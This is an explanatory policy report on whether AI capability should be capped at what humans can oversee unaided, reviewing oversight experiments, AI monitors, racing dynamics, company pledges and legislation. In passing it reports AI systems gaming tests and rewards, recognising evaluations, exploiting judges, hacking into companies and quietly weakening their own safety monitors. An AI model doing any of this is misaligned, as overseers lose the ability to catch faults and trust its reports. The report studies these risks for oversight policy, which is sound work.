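There is a good case for letting governments or an international body decide how many missed faults are acceptable and how much useful work is worth giving up to avoid them, because the choice affects the public. Checking whether a particular model meets the standard is a separate, technical task. The auditors would need the base model, the test text, the training records and the right to run their own tests. They would also need to be independent of the developer, which may already have paid to train a model beyond the limit.

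## What AI-assisted oversight adds and what it risks

OpenAI's plan would let AI monitors supply much of the evidence for raising a limit on capability. That makes sense only if AI help makes people better at judging AI systems. Researchers have tested this since 2022 by comparing people's judgments with and without help. The right kind of help often raises average accuracy. When the assistant is wrong, help improves accuracy much less and can even reduce it.

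### Giving a human judge an assistant

In the simplest method, one model produces a piece of work and a second model, or another copy of the first, lists possible faults. A person checks the list and then judges the work. The developer trains this critic much like a chatbot, by rewarding criticisms that people find useful, and then uses it to help people rate the model it criticises. As the model improves, the developer repeats both steps.

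OpenAI built a critic called CriticGPT in 2024. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports that CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but that people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. The paper also mentions that a critic that reports more faults tends to report more that don't exist.

In 2022, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* tested a cruder approach, in which participants simply chatted with an assistant that often made mistakes. The experiment was a version of "sandwiching", in which researchers choose a task where a model knows more than the participants but less than experts. The participants must get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and their results are then judged by experts or, as in this experiment, against an answer key.

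Ten paid participants, five per task, each answered 100 multiple-choice questions with the assistant and then another 100 without it. One task used exam questions that often needed specialist knowledge. In the other, participants had five minutes to answer a question about a 5,000-word story, too little time to read it.

| Who answered | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
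| The model alone, at its best | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |

The participants added scrutiny that the model lacked. They learned to trust its facts but not its arithmetic, asked it for quotations they could check against the story, and restarted the conversation to see whether it would give the same answer again.

The gain is probably smaller than it looks. The researchers excluded one participant in each group who had done very well alone, because the experiment needed people who knew less than the model. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which real overseers don't. Participants working alone couldn't search the web, although the unaided limit allows search engines.

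Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave people the more realistic job of checking 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. Their AI fact-checker searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them, and gave a verdict with a confidence score. It was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individuals and 80.6% for a majority vote among them.

The researchers then had people judge the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident and accepted the AI's verdict on the rest. On those 280, the people's majority vote was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI, so dividing the work raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

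They also tested which parts of the AI's output helped people with the 280 difficult sentences by showing different parts to separate groups of about 70 people. Individuals working alone were right 69.3% of the time, and those who saw search results with quotations were right 73.3% of the time. No other version made a significant difference, including those that showed the AI's reasoning or verdict and one that showed two opposing arguments.

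The version that worked was therefore the one most like a conventional tool. A model chose the quotations, but people still had to weigh the evidence themselves, as they do with a search engine.

With this help and a majority vote, the combined process reached 91.3%. Some of that gain probably came from the raters having more experience. In a later round, the same division of work reached 90.3% when the raters had no help.

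The published percentages imply that the final process still got about 167 sentences wrong, and that the AI was confident about roughly 125 of these and nobody checked its verdicts. Better human reviewers, with or without AI assistance, could not have caught those errors.

### Debate between two models

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two copies of a model defend opposite answers to a question. They exchange arguments and replies for a fixed number of rounds. A judge who knows less than the debaters then picks the more convincing side, and in training the winner earns the reward.

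Proponents of debate hope that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie. If one debater claims that a long program is safe, the other can point to the line with the flaw, and the judge only has to understand that line. The judge can still go wrong if the flaw is spread across many steps that each look reasonable.

Early studies of debate had mixed results, as Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recount in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that short debates didn't help people answer questions about long stories. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. Khan and colleagues reported in 2024 that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges in the same kind of setting.

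The hidden text matters a great deal because an honest debater can quote it. Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that without hidden text, debate didn't consistently beat having the judge answer directly. An overseer of a very capable system usually has the same documents as the system but can't understand them, so the successes of 2023 and 2024 are only partial evidence that debate would help there.

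Carro and colleagues removed the hidden text and tested 507 people in five experiments. The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. People in one group chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Another group questioned a single AI adviser that had to defend one of the statements, whether or not it was true, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

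After reading a debate, people scored less than eight percentage points above the 50% they would get by guessing between two statements. The researchers had arranged for about half the participants to start with a mistaken belief about the topic, and the debate group started below 50%, which left more room to improve. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model than the debaters, got 85% right before reading any debate. Debate moved people towards the truth but conveyed only a small part of the information the models had.

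Combining several people's verdicts helped more. When the researchers weighted votes by each person's confidence, accuracy reached 65.3%, up from 45.8% before the debate. Having people discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy further.

A developer can't safely save money by replacing human judges with weaker models. After reading debates, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. To use debate in large-scale training, developers would need automated judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies this use of debate. Carro and colleagues cite two 2026 results on it. In one, training with debate reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary AI feedback. In the other, it made a model better at mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

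### Critiques of critiques

A criticism of a piece of work may be easier to judge than the work itself, because the critic has said where to look. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea to further levels of critique. A model writes two answers to a question, then two critiques that compare the answers, then two critiques that compare those critiques. At whichever level the process stops, a person reads everything so far and gives a final answer. Unlike the judge of a debate, this person may reject both sides.

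The researchers tested 32 graduates, most of them professional data annotators, on exam questions that the AI answered better than they did. The models were a smaller and a larger version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

| Exam and model | Alone | Judging AI answers | Judging AI critiques | Judging critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, smaller | 44% | 53% | 56% | 55% |
| Mathematics, larger | 44% | 69% | 70% | 66% |
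| English, smaller | 34% | 59% | 67% | 64% |
| English, larger | 34% | 67% | 64% | 72% |

People gained most from seeing the AI's answers. Further levels raised or lowered the result by a few percentage points, and on a 64-question test three points is only about two questions. People usually beat the AI output they were judging, by up to nine points, so they were not just copying it.

In the same paper, people also judged other people's work. On high-school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66% for a first answer to 83% for a critique, 91% for a critique of critiques and 94% one level higher. But each level uses more labour, which could explain much of the gain. A majority vote among seven people who answered independently, which takes about as much work as the whole chain, scored 86%. The chain scored eight points higher than the vote in mathematics and ten points higher on an English test.

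In the AI experiment, the researchers dropped every question that the model always got wrong, because all its answers would have been alike. This makes the experiment less relevant to the unaided limit, since overseers most need help with those questions.

### Monitoring actions and reasoning

Unlike critiques and debates, which help people judge something they are already looking at, automated monitoring determines what they look at.

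An AI agent typically writes a chain of thought and then takes an action such as running a command. The developer's software sends the action, the reasoning or both to a second model, along with a description of the behaviour to watch for. The second model scores how suspicious this material looks. Nobody intervenes unless the score is above a set threshold, in which case the software blocks the action or alerts a person, who reads the record and decides what to do.

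Suppose agents take 10,000 actions a day, ten of which are harmful, and an AI monitor flags nine of those along with 1% of the harmless ones. People then have about 109 alerts to read instead of 10,000 actions. But nobody sees the remaining harmful action each day, and lowering the monitor's threshold for flagging to catch it would produce more false alarms.

Reading the chain of thought can reveal a bad plan before any single action looks wrong. For example, an agent might write that it is going to alter a test so that its faulty program passes. This works only if the model needs to reason in writing and its writing reflects what it does. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor through its chain of thought. The method may therefore weaken as models become more capable and the need for oversight grows.

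Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has described steps by which companies adopt AI. He puts Anthropic on the third, moving towards the fourth. Bodkin and colleagues note that at the third step, people intervene only when something gets flagged. At the fourth, hundreds to thousands of agents run at once, most of them started by Claude. Neither step requires anyone to check that people understand the work.

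Bodkin and colleagues also found no documented case of a frontier developer using scalable oversight protocols in production. The human experiments are mostly about critique and debate, so they provide little evidence about the monitoring that developers rely on.

### Automated alignment researchers

AI can also do safety research and leave people to assess the results. In August 2026, Anthropic reported a trial of this in *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures*. Claude worked autonomously, training models to do better on public benchmarks that measure ten categories of alignment failure. For all ten, it found fixes that improved the benchmark scores without making the models less capable.

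People could assess this work without following every step Claude took, because the benchmarks already existed and anyone with the resulting models could rerun them. This is an advantage over research with no agreed measure of success, such as the open-ended questions that Kirgis and colleagues gave to AI agents.

A benchmark is still weaker evidence than a proof, because a model might score better by learning what the benchmark rewards rather than by behaving better. To tell which happened, people could write new tests that Claude had never seen, covering the same kind of failure in unfamiliar situations, and run them on the repaired models. For the check to be unaided, people would also have to judge the results themselves.

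### Errors that overseer and overseen share

An AI overseer can't help with a fault that it also misses, and two copies of a model are likely to miss the same faults. Wen, Lou and colleagues measured this by having models compare two answers and then give their own. A mid-sized Qwen model answered correctly 98.4% of the time when both answers were right, 55.5% when one was wrong (little better than picking one of the two at random), and 1.1% when both were wrong.

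Adding levels of critique didn't help. Given two wrong critiques, the Qwen model recovered 1.6% of the time, and 1.3% one level higher. The recovery rate for Google's Gemma2 9B started at 13.6% and fell to 4.8% and then 2.7%. These are small, older models, and current ones may correct themselves better. But the result shows how a chain of critiques can lead every level to agree on the same mistake.

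Using different models may reduce the problem. In one experiment by Carro and colleagues, panels of seven AI judges read a debate and then discussed it. When all seven were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, their accuracy went from 50.9% before the discussion to 48.1% after it. Mixed panels of models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI improved from 58.3% to 64.3%. The researchers also gave the mixed panels varied personas, so the mix of models may not explain the whole difference.

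People share some of AI's errors too. On the difficult sentences in the Google DeepMind study, people working alone were wrong 38.5% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 28.7% when it was right. They were still usually right where the AI was wrong, so they remained a useful check.

### Deferring to the assistant

The same study shows why an AI's verdict can fail to help even when its evidence does. People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were right about 85% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 71.3% without help. When the AI was wrong, they did significantly worse than people without help, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Quotations alone raised accuracy to 79.3% when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong.

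The researchers warned raters in several places that the AI's evidence could mislead them and that its verdicts might be wrong, but many still relied on the AI too much.

Deferring to an AI assistant can be sensible for someone who wants a high score, but an overseer's job is to catch the assistant's mistakes. If the assistant is right about 95% of outputs and a person alone is right about 75%, the person does best on average by always agreeing with it. In a batch of 1,000 outputs, though, they would then be wrong about all 50 that the assistant gets wrong, whereas working alone they might get 30 or more of those right.

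AI assistance can also make people overconfident. In the 2022 chat experiment, participants' average confidence on exam questions rose from 54% to 80% with the assistant's help, while their accuracy rose from 57% to 75%. When the researchers combined the participants' answers, the group had the highest possible confidence on 84 questions and got 19% of them wrong. Some participants had accepted false claims because the assistant made the claims sound plausible. *Confirmation bias* (2025) likewise concludes from two studies that it is hard to usefully help judges who know that an AI is usually right.

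Some habits seem to protect people from accepting an AI's wrong answers. One participant in the chat experiment asked for individual facts and definitions before asking the whole question, to avoid believing a wrong answer from the start. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* cites earlier research that found human-AI teams do worse when the AI gives its answer before the person has tried the problem.

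### Losing the skill to check

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial automation, warned in 1983 that automation can make a system harder for people to oversee, partly because their skills decay as they practise less. They still have to step in when the machine fails, which is usually when the problem is hardest.

Shen and Tamkin found this kind of effect in programmers learning a new library. Those who used AI were worse at reading and debugging code, understood the concepts less well, and on average didn't save a significant amount of time. But these programmers were failing to acquire a skill, and experienced reviewers may not lose theirs at the same rate. The evidence on experts is mostly testimony, such as the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam's remark that researchers are "losing the ability and the will to take true ownership" of model-driven work.

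The fact-checkers at Google DeepMind instead became more accurate without help, improving from 75.1% to 82.7% as the pool of raters gained experience. After that, the AI's quotations no longer helped them, and seeing its full output with verdicts and confidence made them significantly less accurate. Many of these raters had used the assistant between the two tests, so using AI doesn't have to prevent people from learning. However, they had kept making the judgements themselves, and their task was the same each time.

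A company that uses AI assistance could protect its reviewers' skills by regularly having them judge work without the assistant, including work with known faults. This would also show whether the reviewers were getting worse. It would take up some of the time that the assistant saves, and a company under pressure to release a product might easily drop it.

### AI that helps build its own monitors

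Krueger's problem of the missing base case gets worse if AI systems also write the tests and monitors meant to show that an assistant is safe.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could happen. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The reviewers examined one that Google DeepMind published for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and they point out that the company uses AI to build, evaluate and interpret the safety systems meant to constrain AI.

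In their example, a misaligned model contributes code to a monitoring system or a safety test. It adds a search pattern that skips certain files, or lowers a pass mark. The reviewers let the small change through because they trust AI-written code. Nothing goes wrong at first. Months later, the company tests a more capable model against the weakened standard, and the new model passes.

The second route does not require a misaligned model. A team gives an AI system more and more of the work on its monitors because the system has done well so far. Eventually nobody on the team understands the monitors well enough to notice when they stop working.

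The reviewers rated deliberate sabotage as having low to moderate but rising plausibility, and gradual over-reliance as highly plausible unless a company has robust oversight. They had little contact with Google DeepMind and worked mostly from published documents, so they were analyzing what could happen rather than reporting an incident.

People could partly avoid relying on AI to check AI by reviewing the monitoring code without AI help. This code is far shorter than everything it monitors, so even a company that can't read all its agents' work could read it. But much of an AI monitor's judgement comes from a neural network, which nobody can check line by line. People would have to test the network on cases they had written themselves and whose answers they already knew.

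### Requiring both judges to approve

Under Krueger's rule in *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research*, people with AI help and people without it must both approve a system. This looks like a compromise between allowing AI-assisted oversight and limiting AI to what humans can oversee unaided. How much the rule adds depends on whether the two groups make the same mistakes.

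Suppose unaided judges miss 30% of bad outputs and aided judges miss 10%. If their errors are independent, unaided judges also miss 30% of the bad outputs that aided judges miss, so together they miss 3% (0.30 × 0.10). If their errors overlap completely, unaided judges miss everything that aided judges miss, so adding the unaided check leaves the miss rate at 10%.

False alarms accumulate because either the unaided or the aided judges can reject an output. The table uses 1,000 outputs, 20 of them bad, and assumes that unaided judges wrongly reject 10% of good outputs and aided judges 5%.

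| Who must approve | Bad outputs approved | Good outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided judges | 6 | 98 |
| Aided judges | 2 | 49 |
| Both, with independent errors | 0.6 | 142 |
| Both, with fully overlapping errors | 2 | 98 |

The overlap is probably in between. If it were halfway, with unaided judges missing 65% of what aided judges missed, the two groups together would miss 6.5%. A developer could reduce the overlap by using different people for the two groups and not showing the unaided judges the AI's opinion. A system that hides its faults would increase the overlap, because it would look for faults that both groups would miss.

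The double check is most valuable as protection against a bad assistant. If the assistant became so misleading that aided judges approved everything, the pair would still miss only 30%. This protection disappears if unaided judges approve work they don't understand because they assume the aided judges will catch any problems.

If unaided reviewers instead reject whatever they can't judge, the developer can't deploy anything beyond the unaided limit. They also still have to examine everything, so the double check doesn't relieve a shortage of reviewers. Krueger's rule is therefore better understood as the unaided limit with an extra filter than as a midpoint between the two policies.

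Error rates are harder to measure for whole systems, which Krueger had in mind, than for individual outputs. A developer might review thousands of outputs a week but release only a few models a year, too few to show whether its two groups were missing 3% of dangerous systems or 10%. To find out, it would have to build test models with known faults and see how many each group caught.

### What each policy risks and gives up

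A developer that limits AI to what people can oversee without its help gives up much of what frontier systems can do, or at least the speed at which they do it. It also gives up automated safety research that people can't assess by themselves, so it may be slower to understand AI's dangers. It can still use AI to point out faults that people then confirm.

The main risk of limiting AI capability to what humans can oversee unaided is that developers will overestimate their reviewers. People working without AI make many mistakes, and banning AI assistance doesn't correct them. If reviewers catch 70% of serious faults and the developer believes they catch 95%, the capability limit will be too high, and the developer will have given up AI assistance that might have revealed the error.

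A developer that relies on AI assistance can keep the more capable systems and examine far more of their work, and its verdicts may well be more accurate on average. The worst risk is that the assistant fails without anyone noticing, because it shares the blind spots of the system it is checking, reviewers have stopped questioning it, or AI wrote the test that should have exposed the problem. Chains of AI overseers add to this risk because every overseer in the chain has to succeed, as in the calculations by Engels and colleagues.

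A developer whose reviewers all use AI gives up an independent standard for checking their verdicts. It can't tell how good the reviewers' own judgement is, so it can't tell how much of each verdict comes from the assistant. It could preserve that standard by paying for regular tests of reviewers working without AI, but the tests would cover only work that people can still judge unaided.

The unaided limit is also easier to reverse than reliance on AI assistance. A developer that has kept to the limit can start using assistance as soon as somebody shows it to be reliable. After years of relying on assistance, a developer may find that its staff can no longer do without it, and that the systems it wants to check have produced most of its monitors, tests and records.

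## Whether a limit could hold against competition

A developer that keeps to the unaided limit gives up capability and speed, and a rival that ignores the limit can use both to win the first developer's customers. The table sets out this problem in a standard form from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Two developers each decide whether to keep or break the limit, and each wants the highest score it can get. The scores are invented.

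| | B keeps the limit | B breaks the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the limit | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A breaks the limit | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Both developers would rather keep the limit together than break it together. But whatever B does, A gains a point by breaking it, getting 4 instead of 3 if B keeps the limit and 2 instead of 1 if B breaks it. The same is true for B, so both break the limit and end up with 2 points each.

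A penalty can change that. If inspectors catch violations with probability p and impose a penalty of F points, breaking the limit gains a developer 1 − pF on average. It stops paying once

p × F > 1

The penalty must exceed two points if inspectors catch half of all violations, and ten points if they catch a tenth.

Developers that compete for years might also restrain each other without an inspector. Suppose each keeps the limit until it discovers that the other has broken it, and then breaks it for good. A violator collects 4 points a quarter until its rival finds out and 2 a quarter after that, instead of a steady 3. If a developer values each quarter δ times as much as the one before, and a violation takes k quarters to come to light, keeping the limit is at least as good as breaking it when

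δ^k ≥ 1/2

δ has to be at least 0.5 if violations are discovered after one quarter and at least 0.84 if they are discovered after a year, so secrecy makes the arrangement much more fragile. The arrangement fails if a developer expects a year's lead to put it permanently ahead, because that developer then has no future cooperation to lose.

### Pledges that depend on rivals

Companies can rewrite their own safety pledges. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, ties stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. The company promised to define its fourth safety level by the time a model reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections, but without the detailed warning-sign tests it had originally promised for the fourth level. Anthropic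 replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a more important pledge, to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company would do the same if it expected pausing alone to give it the lowest score in the table.

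OpenAI has a similar escape clause. Luisa Rodriguez (2026), a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, says OpenAI updated its safety framework in 2025 to say it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them.

Conditional pledges like these have some value. When developers compete repeatedly, one reason for each to keep the limit is that the others would abandon it in response to a violation. But this works only if at least one developer keeps the limit from the start and the others can see that it does. If each developer judges for itself whether a rival has exceeded the limit, one mistaken suspicion could lead all of them to abandon it.

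### Pauses and delays

Companies have sometimes held back without waiting for rivals to do the same. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, "at a real competitive cost", to work on safety and security. It complained that it was making such decisions without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards.

The pause is evidence that a leading developer will accept a temporary loss. It is much weaker evidence that a developer would accept a permanent limit, or respect one when its overseers can't judge a model. According to Rodriguez, the people who tested GPT-6 Astra before its release told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether it was safe, partly because Astra identified about half of the tests as tests. OpenAI released it anyway, although under the unaided limit that uncertainty would have been enough to stop the release.

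Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wants to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continues in the meantime, and that Anthropic will wait longer if the improvements aren't good enough by January. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. It has also paused the general release of new advanced models, and Amodei said this pause had caused "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

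Outsiders can't confirm much of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a software commentator's post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. The company mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus for its stock-market listing in October. A false statement there carries legal risk, so the commentator believes Anthropic did move something. That risk acts as a small penalty for lying about the delay, but it wouldn't stop the company from ending the delay early.

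How much the delay hurts Anthropic is also uncertain. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors, which is the position of a developer that keeps a limit when others don't. But it released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, and its shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made news. As Tech Trenches acknowledges, funds that follow a share index had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

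Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During the wait, it won't use the model for research meant to make future models more capable, though it may use it for safety work. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days. Competition could explain the difference, since a company can accept a longer wait when its rivals have to wait too, but Anthropic may just want to start small.

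A company that is ahead can slow down for a limited time without falling behind. Suppose it has a four-month lead and its rivals keep up their pace. If it stops completely, they catch up in four months. If it works at half speed, they catch up in eight, and by then it has made four months of progress instead of eight. Either way, the frontier ends up four months behind where it would have been. Amodei wrote in September that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. A company with a lead of a few months can't delay the frontier that long unless its rivals slow down too.

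A company that pauses alone will probably fall further behind as AI does more of the research. OpenAI says that its agents do about three days of work for every day that its human researchers do. Rodriguez argues that a company that pauses for a month now falls about a month behind, but that it could fall several months behind a rival whose AI did all of its research. In the game, this would raise the gain from breaking the limit. If the gain rose from one point to three, p × F would have to exceed 3.

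### The White House accord

Governments could impose the penalty that companies can't impose on each other. The United States has so far mostly relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Donald Trump. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

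The auditor could make violations easier to detect, but the accord is voluntary and has no legal penalty. If F is zero, p × F is zero however good the auditor is. A company might still fear embarrassment or losing staff who care about safety, but it's hard to know whether these fears would outweigh the gain from breaking its word. Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that one company backing out of its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

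### Amodei's proposals for legislation

In the essay that announced the delay, Amodei proposed five rules for companies at or near the frontier:

1. Companies would assess a model's risks before releasing it, and also when they start training a new frontier model or using it internally.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models and audit companies. The authorities could block a release, or internal training and use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
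3. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with nearly the same access as employees.
4. Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, and the responsible agency could extend the wait.
5. The authorities could block the training or use of a model that reached a given level of capability without matching safety and security.

These rules would make violations easier to detect and less worthwhile. They wouldn't limit AI to what humans can oversee unaided, because a company could meet the required safety standard with AI monitors. The waiting period comes closest, since it would give human researchers time to study a new model before it helps to build the next one.

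Blocking a model may be too weak a penalty by itself. If the authorities do nothing more, a developer caught in a violation loses the extra point but keeps the 3 it would have had anyway. F is then 1, so p × F can't exceed 1 even if inspectors catch every violation. A developer would lose nothing by trying except the money it wasted on training, which would add to the penalty. A fine or a longer ban could add more. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through lack of reasonable care, even when they comply with the new rules.

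The rules would also have to cover every developer capable of exceeding the limit. A framework Anthropic proposed in June 2026 would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either have over $500 million in AI revenue or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Anthropic proposed reviewing those thresholds at least once a year because dangerous models will probably need less computing power over time. Until the thresholds were lowered, a smaller developer could exceed the limit without penalty under the framework.

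Critics doubt that the November proposals are strict enough. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, considers the waiting periods too short to stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody knows how to reliably determine how dangerous a model could become, so approving models case by case could legitimize dangerous work. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz of thezvi supports requiring risk reports but doesn't see how to stop an unwilling company from writing one that meets the rule but reveals little.

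Charlie Bullock of LawAI agrees with many of the proposals but distrusts Anthropic's commitment to them. He says the company has supported only one federal bill, an industry draft in October that would have overridden some state laws and let the government block models only when they posed an imminent catastrophic danger. A developer that wants everyone to keep a limit should also want strong enforcement, so one that lobbies for weak enforcement may prefer to race. Amodei has since promised to make passing the five rules one of his top priorities, so Anthropic's lobbying over the next year should be better evidence of its commitment than his essays.

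Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September that would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules exist. The ban would cap AI at what people can do themselves, rather than at what they can oversee without AI assistance.

### China and the United States

A law in one country doesn't bind developers in another. In September, Amodei proposed that companies in democracies agree on common standards first, and that their governments then negotiate with authoritarian ones. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) explains that the companies would need an exemption from American competition law even to discuss some limits with each other. Amodei thought a speed limit on AI that improves itself was just about achievable,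 and compared it to the SALT treaties, which limited American and Soviet nuclear missiles.

Neither the United States nor China welcomed the idea at first. Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and China's state-run *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance, according to Alberto's post *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. Later that month, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, Axios reported.

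The dialogue could help each government learn sooner what the other's developers are doing, though it doesn't set a limit or a penalty. In the repeated game, discovering a violation in two quarters instead of four would lower the patience required from 0.84 to 0.71. An incident channel would speed up discovery only if governments used it to report their own failures, which they would often prefer to hide.

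### What inspectors would have to check

An unaided limit is harder to verify than a limit on missiles or chips, because inspectors can't count how well people judge. They would have to establish several things about a developer:

- which models it has, including those it uses only internally
- what each model can do after thorough elicitation
- what share of serious faults its reviewers catch without AI, and how much sound work they wrongly reject
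- whether the reviewers have time for everything the system produces
- whether they also work without AI when no inspector is present

Measuring how well reviewers find faults is the most manageable part. Suppose the rule requires them to catch 90% of serious faults, and one company's reviewers catch only 80%. If inspectors plant 20 faults and require the reviewers to find at least 18, the company has a 21% chance of passing. If they plant 100 and require 90, the chance falls below 1%. A company might prepare its reviewers for the kinds of fault that inspectors usually plant, so inspectors would have to keep inventing new ones.

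Inspectors can't test a system they don't know about. If they have a one-in-four chance of discovering a hidden model, they would catch only a quarter of such violations even with a perfect test of its overseers, so the penalty would have to be more than four times the gain to deter them.

The incidents of 2026 suggest that outsiders may learn of problems late. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Google disclosed in September, after an inquiry by *The Wall Street Journal*, that Gemini had hacked into three companies in May. Anthropic identified three intrusions by Claude after reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs. These were failures during tests rather than violations of a limit, and a company would have more reason to conceal a deliberate violation.

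The evaluators that Amodei proposes would see much more than occasional visitors do. They would have desks, badges and company computers, and could speak to staff directly. They could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control, although Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but not merely unfavourable findings. They could also watch reviewers do their ordinary work and see whether AI was supplying the judgement. However, Mowshowitz writes that companies haven't given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

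Like the reviewers, inspectors may find far more agent activity in a developer's records than they could read. To check without AI assistance, they could sample records by hand and look at physical evidence such as chip deliveries and electricity use, which would be harder than a log for an AI system inside the company to alter.

### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with suitable computers can run them. If these open-weight models are about four months behind the frontier, a limit that binds only the leading companies won't hold for long. If those companies stopped advancing, open-weight developers that kept up their pace would match them in about four months and then pass them. Catching up would probably take somewhat longer, because some developers train their models on the outputs of stronger ones, a method called distillation, and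 the strongest models would no longer be improving. Amodei wants stricter measures against distillation, along with controls on chips and chipmaking equipment.

Releasing the weights also makes a violation irreversible, because a government can fine the developer but can't recall the copies people have already downloaded. Anyone with a copy can train the model further, connect it to new tools and remove restrictions on its speed. The unaided limit covers what a model can do after these changes, so the developer would have to show that people could oversee the model however users modified it.

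The game assumes two developers who can watch and punish each other. With open weights, there may be millions of users, each very unlikely to be noticed. Inspectors would do better to act before the weights are released, while they have only one developer to deal with, and to use the number of chips in a training run to decide where to look.

Open-weight models may already be past the limit. By April 2026, reviewers at the software company that He and colleagues studied had too little time to review AI-written code. If open-weight models lag the frontier by four months, those available in December would be about as capable as August's frontier models, and so no less able than April's models to produce more code than people can review.

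### Going back to the limit

If frontier models already exceed what humans can oversee unaided, companies would have to restrict or withdraw systems they already sell. A freeze on capability would be much easier. As Rodriguez notes, developers could stop building more powerful models tomorrow and people could go on using ChatGPT and Claude as they do now. But a freeze would leave in use the coding agents that already produce more code than people have time to check.

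A company that runs a model on its own computers could slow the model down or restrict the form of its answers. But the company could appear to comply while using the unrestricted model for its own research. To make the restrictions hard to remove, it might have to keep the weights on machines it can't reconfigure without an outside body's consent.

Some models would probably still be too capable to keep. The company would have to delete or lock away every copy, including backups and those held by cloud providers. Inspectors could watch it destroy the copies it declared but couldn't prove it had declared them all. For models whose weights are already public, a government could at most stop large companies from offering them and make it harder to get enough chips to run thousands of copies.

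Customers would need time to adapt. A company such as Google, where AI writes most of the new code, can't quickly replace its agents with people, especially if its reviewers are out of practice at working without AI. A government could lower the permitted speed in stages and retest reviewers at each stage.

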